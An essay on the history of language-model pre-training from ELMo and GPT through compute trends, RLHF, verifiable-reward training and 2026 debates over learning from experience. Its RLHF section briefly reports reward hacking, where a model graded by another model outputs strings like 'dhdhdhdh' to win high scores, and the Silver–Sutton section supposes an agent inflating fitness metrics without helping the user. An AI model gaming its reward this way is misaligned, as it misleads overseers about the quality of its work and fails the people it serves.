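In February 2018, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, presented ELMo, the context-dependent word vectors in GLUE's best early system. To produce them, they trained an LSTM language model on about 30 million sentences, reading both forward and backward. ELMo's vector for word k combines the vectors from the model's layers:

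ELMoₖ = γ · Σ sⱼ · hₖⱼ, with the sum running over the layers j

hₖⱼ is layer j's vector for the word. The weights sⱼ and the overall scale γ are learned separately for each task. "Play" can have one vector in a sentence about the theater and another in a sentence about football.

Peters and colleagues added these vectors to existing systems for six tasks and set a new record on every one. On SQuAD, the reading test, the vectors raised the F1 score of an improved version of BiDAF from 81.1 to 85.8, which removed about a quarter of its errors. But ELMo only improved the existing networks and did not replace them, so each task still used a network that researchers had designed for it.

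OpenAI's GPT, released in June 2018, did replace them. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues first trained a language model on more than 7,000 unpublished books. They used a Transformer, a network that Google researchers had introduced a year earlier. It relies on attention instead of recurrence, so each word can draw directly on every earlier word in the passage. In a recurrent network, information from 300 words back has to survive 300 updates. The Transformer can also process all the words in a training passage at once, which suits graphics processors.

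Radford and colleagues then fine-tuned a copy of the model for each task by making this sum as large as possible:

log P(label | text) + 0.5 · log P(text)

The first part rewards the correct label, and the second continues training the model to predict words in the task's own text. The researchers rewrote each task as a single string of text so that very different tasks could use the same network. For natural language inference, they joined the premise and the hypothesis with a marker. For a multiple-choice question, they ran the network once for each option and compared the scores. A task with three possible labels needed an output layer with only about 2,300 new parameters, whereas BiDAF had used 2.6 million parameters for one task.

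GPT beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tasks. These are some of the scores published by OpenAI:

| Task | Best earlier score | GPT |
|---|---:|---:|
| Choosing the right ending for a short story | 77.6 | 86.5 |
| English exams from Chinese schools | 53.3 | 59.0 |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 35.0 | 45.4 |
| Inference on MultiNLI | 80.6 | 82.1 |
| Inference on SNLI | 89.3 | 89.9 |
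| Sentiment of film reviews | 93.2 | 91.3 |
| Inference with only 2,490 examples | 61.7 | 56.0 |
| GLUE, the average over several tasks | 68.9 | 72.8 |

GPT's gains were largest on the story-ending and grammar tasks and tiny on SNLI, where earlier systems could already exploit clues in the hypotheses. GPT did badly on the smallest inference dataset, so pre-training had not removed the need for labeled examples.

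Radford and colleagues also tested how much of the improvement came from pre-training. On eight tasks, the full system averaged 74.7, and the same Transformer without pre-training averaged 59.9. A pre-trained LSTM, an older type of network, averaged 69.1, more than nine points above the Transformer without pre-training.

In October 2018, Google presented BERT, which learns to fill in missing words. GPT reads from left to right, so it represents each word using only what comes before it, while BERT can also use what comes after. In "She went to the ___ to borrow a book", the most useful word, "book", follows the gap. Google trained the larger version of BERT, with about 340 million parameters, on books and Wikipedia, and this version raised the best GLUE score to 80.5. *Contextual Word Representations* (2019) reports that BERT cut the error on SQuAD by a further 45% relative to ELMo, and notes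 that a single idea rarely helps so much on so many different tasks.

For SQuAD, Google's researchers added only a small output layer to BERT, like the one in BiDAF. They no longer needed the parts of BiDAF that connected the question and paragraph. Other researchers could download BERT and fine-tune it for their own tasks, as the Allen Institute did for Aristo.

### Tasks without labeled examples

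GPT and BERT still needed a fine-tuned copy for each task, but while training GPT, OpenAI had noticed that the model could do some tasks without fine-tuning. To judge a film review, the researchers added the word "very" after it and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. This method was right about 80% of the time. Results on several other tasks were much weaker, but they improved steadily as the model got better at predicting text.

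OpenAI explored this further with GPT-2, which it announced in February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, making it 12 times the size of GPT, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI let us generate text with an AI model*. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages, up from about 5 gigabytes for GPT. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper on GPT-2, described existing AI systems as "narrow experts rather than competent generalists". It suggested that a language model might become more general because ordinary text already contains examples of many tasks. A web page may include a question followed by its answer, or a French sentence followed by its translation, and predicting the second part requires doing the task.

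Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 reached an F1 of 55 on CoQA, a test of conversations about a passage. This matched or beat three of four systems trained on CoQA's 127,000 examples, but was far below the best. GPT-2 scored only 5 BLEU when translating English to French, while the attention network of 2014 had reached 28.5 after training on translations. OpenAI had removed most pages in other languages from the training text, so GPT-2 had seen very little French. In early 2019, GPT-2 was a poor replacement for a good specialized system. But no earlier system had attempted so many language tasks with one network and no labels, and its writing stayed coherent for several paragraphs. OpenAI at first withheld the largest version because it feared misuse.

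### How much computation each route received

In May 2018, a month before GPT, OpenAI published *AI and compute*, an analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of the largest AI training runs. It found that the computation in these runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and had grown more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. It measured computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ additions or multiplications per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

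When they could not count operations directly, they multiplied the number of processors by their speed, the training time, and the share of that speed that programs typically achieve. For GPT, OpenAI calculated:

8 graphics cards × 30 days × 0.012 petaflop/s × 0.33 ≈ 0.96 petaflop/s-days

Jozefowicz and colleagues trained their best language model on 32 slower cards for three weeks, which comes to about 0.93 petaflop/s-days by the same method. AlexNet took 0.0058, according to the methods section of OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. Multiplying that by 300,000 puts AlphaGo Zero at about 1,700.

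OpenAI did not publish a training time for GPT-2, but the size of the model and its text allow a rough estimate. For each token, meaning a word or piece of a word, a language model needs about six operations per parameter. Two are the multiplication and addition that produce the prediction, and the other four are for working out how to change the parameter. Forty gigabytes of text contain roughly 10 billion tokens, so one pass through the text took

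6 × 1.5 billion × 10 billion = 9 × 10¹⁹ operations

or about one petaflop/s-day. Twenty passes would have taken about 20. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3,600. For OpenAI Five, Berner and colleagues reported about 770.

| System | Date | What it learned from | Petaflop/s-days, approximately |
|---|---|---|---:|
| AlexNet | 2012 | Labeled photographs | 0.006 |
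| Language model of Jozefowicz and colleagues | February 2016 | Text | 0.9 |
| Google's translation system | September 2016 | Sentences and their translations | 79 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | Self-play | 1,700 to 2,400 |
| GPT | June 2018 | Text, before fine-tuning | 1 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Text | 20, if it made 20 passes |
| OpenAI Five | April 2019 | Self-play | 770 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Text | 3,600 |

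The upper figure for AlphaGo Zero comes from a later estimate by Alex Lyzhov, cited in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022). Lyzhov found that GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero. All these figures are rough, and OpenAI aimed only to be within a factor of two or three. But AlphaGo Zero used well over a thousand times as much computation as GPT, so errors of that size hardly affect the comparison.

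Sevilla and colleagues date the start of a separate trend of very large training runs to AlphaGo in late 2015, so game-playing systems were the first to use computation on this scale. Language models were catching up with them by the end of the decade. The computation used for OpenAI's language models grew nearly 4,000-fold in the two years between GPT and GPT-3, while doubling every 3.4 months would have given about 130-fold growth. The computation used in the largest runs of any kind doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years, according to Lyzhov's post *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*.

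Brockman used the rapid growth in computation to argue that general AI might be near. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, pointed out that the data could just as easily support the opposite conclusion. If recent progress depended on that growth, progress could slow once laboratories could no longer afford it.

### Hardware or the decision to use it

Computers were fast enough to train GPT well before OpenAI did. Jozefowicz and colleagues had used about as much computation on a language model more than two years earlier, and Google had used about 80 times as much on its translation system. The same is probably true of GPT-2. Its parameters take up about 6 gigabytes, and OpenAI was using far more computation on Dota at the time.

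It is less clear whether a laboratory could have trained GPT-3 in 2017. AlphaGo Zero shows that a laboratory could carry out that many operations then, but much of the work consisted of separate games, which different machines can play without exchanging much data. The parts of a large language model have to exchange data constantly. According to Lambda's *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, GPT-3's parameters take up 700 gigabytes at standard precision, while the largest graphics card could hold 48. OpenAI had to divide the model among many cards and trained it on a cluster with fast connections, which Microsoft provided. A laboratory with enough processors in 2017 would still have had to solve the engineering problem of training a model divided among them.

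The Transformer was also unavailable until June 2017. In OpenAI's tests, replacing it with an LSTM lowered the average score by 5.6 points. That comparison may exaggerate the Transformer's advantage, because the LSTM had only one layer and the Transformer had twelve. *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018) found that LSTM language models produced the best word vectors on all four tasks it tested. But those experiments did not fine-tune the language models, and they used models much smaller than GPT-3. The Transformer mattered more as models grew, because a recurrent network such as an LSTM has to read each passage in order, even when more processors are available. In 2016, a laboratory could probably have built a somewhat weaker version of GPT with an LSTM, but GPT-3 would have been much harder to build that way.

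Training text was a smaller obstacle. Jozefowicz and colleagues used a standard collection of sentences in random order, so their model could not learn how one sentence leads to the next. GPT was trained on books, which contained long continuous passages. Books had been available all along, but researchers who only wanted to compare perplexity scores had good reason to use the standard collection.

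Before 2018, researchers also had little evidence that spending more on language models would be worthwhile. Lower perplexity helped speech recognition, and the sentiment neuron worked mainly on reviews. More computation had visibly made game-playing agents stronger, and GPT gave laboratories a similar reason to spend more on text. OpenAI reported that better language models also did better on other tasks. It had used only one machine with eight graphics cards and a few thousand books, and it concluded that there was "significant room for improvement" from more computation and data.

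### OpenAI's priorities six months after GPT

On December 17, 2018, Altman sent Musk an update on OpenAI's work that began with Dota. In the first quarter of 2019, OpenAI wanted to play a final tournament without restrictions on the game, against any professional team that wanted to compete for a large cash prize. After that, OpenAI would consider model-free reinforcement learning "complete". Model-free agents such as OpenAI Five learn which actions work without learning to predict what will happen next in their environment. Part of the team would then return to the one-on-one game with agents that did learn to make such predictions.

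The robot hand came next. Altman expected it to solve a Rubik's Cube, do tricks with a pen and rotate Chinese balls in the same quarter. Later in the year, OpenAI would try putting two hands on two arms.

Altman mentioned language only after that, writing that OpenAI was "also making fast progress" on it. For 2019, he hoped for "a good dialogue bot" and a system that could generate short stories. He also hoped that unsupervised learning would lead to image classification models that never make a mistake a person would not make. The update then turned to agents that built simple structures together and played laser tag.

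The order may not reflect OpenAI's priorities. Altman may have started with Dota because Musk had followed that project closely, and OpenAI blacked out a passage right after the sentences about stories and dialogue, which may have said more about language. But Altman gave detailed plans and dates for Dota and the robot hand, and expressed only a hope for language in the following year. GPT-2 appeared two months later and could already write short stories of a kind. The Dota match in April still had restrictions, and the hand did not solve a Rubik's Cube until October.

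### The Bitter Lesson

In March 2019, Rich Sutton published "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay on the lessons of 70 years of AI research. He argued that general methods that can use more computation eventually win by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. According to Sutton, researchers usually prefer to build in what they know about a problem, which is satisfying and helps at first. But the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can make it harder to benefit from faster computers later.

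Sutton gave four examples. In chess, massive search defeated programs built around human understanding of the game. In Go, search and learning from self-play did the same about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems that relied on knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract, and deep learning then improved on the statistical methods with even less built-in knowledge. Computer vision moved from hand-designed features to convolutional networks. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seemed able to keep improving with more computation.

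Sutton's essay supported large-scale reinforcement learning most directly. AlphaZero combined search and learning without using human games, and OpenAI Five had shown how far an existing algorithm could go with more training. But the argument fits GPT just as well. Its designers built in no knowledge of grammar or of how questions relate to paragraphs, yet it beat networks designed for particular tasks. Sutton expected specialized work, such as semantic parsers with handwritten rules or reading systems built for SQuAD, to lose to more general methods.

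A supporter of reinforcement learning could still object that language models depend on human knowledge, because people wrote all their training text. Sutton wanted machines that could make discoveries as people do, rather than contain what people have already discovered. A supporter of language models could answer that nobody chose which facts or rules the network should learn from the text, and that it learned more of them with more computation. OpenAI Five also depended on human knowledge, since people designed its rewards and wrote its rules for buying items.

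Sutton's essay gave laboratories a reason to scale up general methods, but not a way to choose between learning from text and learning from experience. By March 2019, learning from experience had received far more computation. Anyone who accepted Sutton's argument therefore had a good reason to find out what a language model could do with as much computation as AlphaGo Zero had used.

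## What became of the rival routes, 2020 to 2026

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could do many tasks after reading a few examples in its input, without any fine-tuning, but it was hard to direct. When someone asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might continue with more requests of the same kind, as a list on a web page would. OpenAI fixed this with reinforcement learning. Over the next six years, laboratories also revived most of the other rival routes as additions to language models.

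### Learning what people prefer

The method came from work on games and simulated robots. Some goals are easy to recognize but hard to write down as a reward, as the burning boat in CoastRunners had shown. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people two short clips of an agent and asked which was better. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the choices:

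P(clip 1 is better) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model assigns to the two clips. If R₁ is 2 and R₂ is 1, the model gives clip 1 a 73% chance of being chosen. Training raises the probability that the model gives to the choices people made. The agent then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model in place of a score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. Results on Atari games were more mixed.

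OpenAI applied the same idea to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). People first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked several of its own answers to the same request, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model with PPO, the method behind OpenAI Five, to maximize

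r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to request x, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the model before this stage. The second term grows when the new model gives an answer a much higher probability than the old one did. This term is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a long enough search will find answers that it scores too highly. Karpathy has described the same problem in systems where one language model grades another's work. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the model in training may start producing a string like "dhdhdhdh" because it gets a high grade.

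People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI used nearly the same method for ChatGPT.

### Answers that a program can check

A reward model is unnecessary when a program can check the answer, by comparing a final number with the correct one in mathematics or running code on test cases. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, learned from such checks to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. It solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American high school mathematics contest, with a single attempt at each, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%.

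OpenAI published few details, but the Chinese company DeepSeek explained its own version in the paper on DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers. A correct one gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, apart from a small reward for using the right format. The training program then calculates how much better each answer did than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

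If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets an A of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on the size of each change, as in PPO. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. DQN had the same difficulty in Montezuma's Revenge, where it almost never reached a reward it could learn from.

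Pre-training makes that outcome much rarer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right one time in 1,000, and 16 random guesses include a right one about 1.6% of the time. A network with random weights would do worse, because it would rarely write a number at all. DeepSeek's pre-trained model was right 15.6% of the time before any reinforcement learning. On a problem where it has that chance, a group of 16 includes at least one correct answer about 93% of the time. DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, without showing it any worked solutions before reinforcement learning, and its score rose to 71.0%. The 15.6% is an average, however, and the reward is still sparse on problems where the model's chance is close to zero.

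Some researchers suspect that this kind of training adds little to what models already learned in pre-training. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given hundreds. This suggests that the training mostly made models more likely to produce solutions they could already find occasionally. Two proofs from 2026 make this harder to believe of the newest systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines, and a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

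Karpathy wrote in a review of 2025, quoted by Willison (2025), that reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards had become the major new stage in training language models. According to Mowshowitz, Karpathy calls reinforcement learning terrible but says everything else people have tried is worse. The method checks only the final answer and then reinforces all the steps that led to it, including mistaken ones.

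Demand for checkable tasks has also created a market for the kind of training environment that OpenAI gave away with Gym and Universe. Halluminate, a nine-person company, sells environments for financial work to four leading American AI laboratories. Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, puts its annualized revenue in the mid-eight figures, or roughly $50 million.

### Unfamiliar games and ordinary software

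Language models now also play games, including ones they have never seen. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based puzzle games without instructions. At each step, an agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and a list of legal actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). It has to work out what the objects are, what its actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares how many actions the agent needs on each level with how many people needed when they first saw the game. An agent gets 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

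This is close to the test that Lake and colleagues had wanted when they compared DQN with people learning Frostbite. Scores rose very quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup (%) | Adapted setup (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| March | Best frontier model at launch | 0.51 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
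| By early December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |
| By early December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

The last three rows come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup carries forward only the notes the model selects, while the adapted one also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI had argued for the importance of these differences in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard setup is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same software. The adapted scores are a better guide to what a model can do when set up well. GPT-6 Astra scored higher with the adapted setup, and the whole test cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

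GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. According to ARC Prize, it turned each unfamiliar game into a short set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. Zeng and colleagues built software that makes models do this explicitly: the model writes the game's rules as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan moves. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, this reached 99% on the public games, though the researchers reran low-scoring games on a stronger model and kept the better result. Marcus had argued in 2018 for combining neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols, and in these systems the network itself writes the symbolic program.

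Computer use has followed a similar course. OSWorld, a benchmark from 2024, has 369 tasks in ordinary software, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. A program checks the results. People completed about 72% of the tasks, and the best model at the time completed 12%. OpenAI's first computer-using agent reached 38% in January 2025. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 on a revised version of the test. Unlike the agents in Universe, these models start with knowledge of common controls such as a "Save" button.

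### Robots that borrow from the web

Zaremba had blamed the end of OpenAI's robotics work on a shortage of data. A vision-language-action model partly makes up for that shortage by starting from a model already trained on pictures and text from the web. Google DeepMind introduced the term with RT-2 in 2023. RT-2 divides the range of each part of a robot's movement into 256 steps and writes the step number as if it were a word. If a gripper can move 10 cm either way along a line, one step is a little under a millimeter. The same network can therefore answer a question about a picture in words or move an arm by writing a string of numbers.

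Google trained RT-2 on web data and about 130,000 demonstrations that people had given on 13 robots over 17 months. It succeeded 62% of the time with objects, backgrounds and rooms that were not in the demonstrations, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which had not been trained on web data. It could pick up a rock when asked for something to use as a hammer, although no demonstration had covered this. The web data helped it use movements from the demonstrations in new situations, but did not teach it new movements.

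Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, later added reinforcement learning. Its π*0.6 model, from November 2025, learned first from demonstrations and then from its own attempts on real robots, with people stepping in to correct some mistakes. On some of the hardest tasks, the second stage more than doubled the number completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. As with DeepSeek-R1, reinforcement learning came after imitation because a model that already succeeds some of the time can learn from those successes.

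### Knowledge bases as something to look things up in

Knowledge bases survived as sources that language models query. When someone asks which states border Texas, a model can write the database query, run it and put the result into a sentence. Systems such as SEMPRE existed only to write such queries. The model can interpret ordinary phrasing, while the facts stay in a database that people can check and update without retraining the model. In October 2025, Wikimedia's German branch opened a service that lets AI systems search Wikidata by meaning instead of exact words.

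Language models now build knowledge bases as well. GraphRAG, which Microsoft researchers presented in 2024, uses a language model to extract the people, things and relations in a collection of documents and summarize each cluster of related items. This helps answer questions about the whole collection, such as what its main themes are. A search for a few matching passages tends to miss the answers to such questions. The old weaknesses remain, including missing facts and queries that use the wrong relation.

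### The case that text had to come first

Karpathy and others conclude that trial and error could not teach agents much without the representations that text supplied. The best evidence is that starting from a pre-trained model helped in several unrelated fields. Web agents that had clicked at random began to finish tasks, and RT-2 did about twice as well in unfamiliar settings as a robot trained without web data. DeepSeek's model could start learning from a signal that only marked its answers right or wrong. The criticism about sample efficiency also seems weaker now, because GPT-6 Astra works out a new game in fewer moves than most people need. It was first trained on far more text than any person could read, but Lake and colleagues had never expected a learner to start from nothing.

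Hassabis once doubted that language could ground a machine's understanding, but he has largely dropped that doubt. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* reported in May 2026 that he expected general AI around 2030, possibly in 2029, and that this forecast reflected growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. He has kept part of the older plan, saying in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabi says world models are making progress* that DeepMind always meant to reach general AI through models of the world.

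This side has yet to show that text was necessary. Everyone who succeeded after 2020 started from a pre-trained model, so there is little to compare them with. No laboratory has published an attempt to train a general agent from scratch with the resources that went into GPT-6 Astra. One small result suggests that text may not be needed for every kind of abstract reasoning. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles. The contest's winner, however, reached 91.25% on the private version.

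### The case for experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Rich Sutton set out the opposing view in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025). They concede that reinforcement learning in games never moved from closed problems with one exact reward to the open-ended problems of the real world, and that text gave AI a breadth that game-playing agents lacked. But they think that when the field turned to text, it lost an agent's ability to discover knowledge for itself, as AlphaZero had done in chess and Go.

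Silver and Sutton argue that a system that imitates human thinking is limited by it. A system trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by testing their ideas against the world. RLHF does not remove this limit, because a human rater judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. An expert who reads a cake recipe can reject a good idea because it looks odd, whereas someone who eats the cake can report how it tastes. Silver and Sutton want rewards based on such consequences, using measures such as exam results, heart rates or the strength of a material.

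Their best recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached the silver medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, which a proof system checked. But AlphaProof also started with a pre-trained language model, so it supports the other side at least as well. The proofs of 2026 can also be taken as evidence for either side. They show that systems built on text can go beyond what people have written, which a strict reading of the ceiling would rule out, but those systems had also learned from rewards that did not depend on a rater's opinion.

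Silver and Sutton suggest that a reward combining heart rate, sleep and steps could serve a user who asks to get fitter. Such rewards from the world bring back an old problem, because an agent might raise those numbers without improving anyone's health. Silver and Sutton propose adjusting the reward over time according to the user's satisfaction, but acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed to work.

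### Silver's company and Sutton's

Both have since started companies, and their plans differ more than their joint essay suggests. Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest seed round to date, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin of Sequoia, which invested in the company, describe a plan to use no pre-training or human data and to build an agent that learns only from its own actions "in a world built to teach it". This goes further than the essay, which proposed building on existing foundations.

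Huang and Lin's main evidence is AlphaGo Zero, which remains the clearest case of a system doing better without human data. But Go has exact rules and a winner, and DeepMind went back to imitating human players for AlphaStar. Three of the six senior researchers and executives who joined Silver in 2026 had worked on AlphaStar. Huang and Lin think that Ineffable's agent might rediscover language, but that language, like the one Mordatch and Abbeel's agents developed, would probably not be one that people speak. In April the company had no product, revenue or public roadmap, according to The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver’s Ineffable Intelligence*.

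Sutton founded Oak Lab in July 2026 with Khurram Javed, a former student. He called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" in the announcement, which Constantin (2026) quotes in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. Sutton and Javed start from what they call the big world hypothesis, which Nichols (2026) summarizes in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* as the claim that the world is too large for any model to learn everything in advance. A model therefore has to keep learning while people use it, but today's language models mostly do not, because companies freeze their weights before release.

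Sutton and Javed explained their position in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a Sequoia interview with Huang and Lin. Sutton considers language models both a good and a bad example of his "Bitter Lesson". They made it possible to use enormous amounts of computation, but they rely on internet data, which eventually runs out. Neither founder objects to pre-training. "We can do as much pre-training as we want," Javed said, but he considers it a mistake to stop learning afterward.

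They do object to simulators that people build, which puts them at odds with both Ineffable's plan and the market for training environments. When Huang mentioned self-driving companies that had trained mostly in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers had built those simulators and repaired them whenever a car behaved differently on the road. He wants an agent to learn its own simulator so it can correct the errors itself.

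The technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns from one new example damages what it knew before. An ordinary update changes every weight w by the same step size α multiplied by g, the slope of the error:

wᵢ ← wᵢ − α · gᵢ

With a step size α of 0.1 and a slope of 2, a weight moves by 0.2, even if it mainly stores something unrelated. Sutton would give each weight its own step size, αᵢ, and have the network learn these values. A weight with a step size of 0.0001 would then move by only 0.0002, while a few others stayed free to change. He would also keep adding new units with random weights, because a network gradually loses the variety it started with. He and his colleagues published a method for adding these units in *Nature* in 2024. Javed thinks nobody could simply apply the full approach to an existing language model, because the network has to learn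 the step sizes from the beginning.

Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" and hopes to have a much better method within a couple of years. Oak's longer-term target is an agent with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts. This is impossible with current hardware, as Javed admitted, because storing the parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts by itself.

DeepMind's MuZero learned models of Atari games, Go, chess and shogi and planned with them in 2019, so Sutton was also too strong in saying that nobody in the field had yet built a system that does this for its world. Silver and Sutton cite MuZero in their own essay. Javed narrowed the claim to models that work at a higher level than the next moment and are built from concepts the agent has discovered for itself. GPT-6 Astra's shorthand for unfamiliar games also comes close to that. But the rules it works out stay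 in its notes and do not alter its weights, whereas the kind of agent Sutton wants would still know the game the next day. Astra's score also fell by more than 35 points when the setup kept only those notes and discarded the rest of its reasoning.
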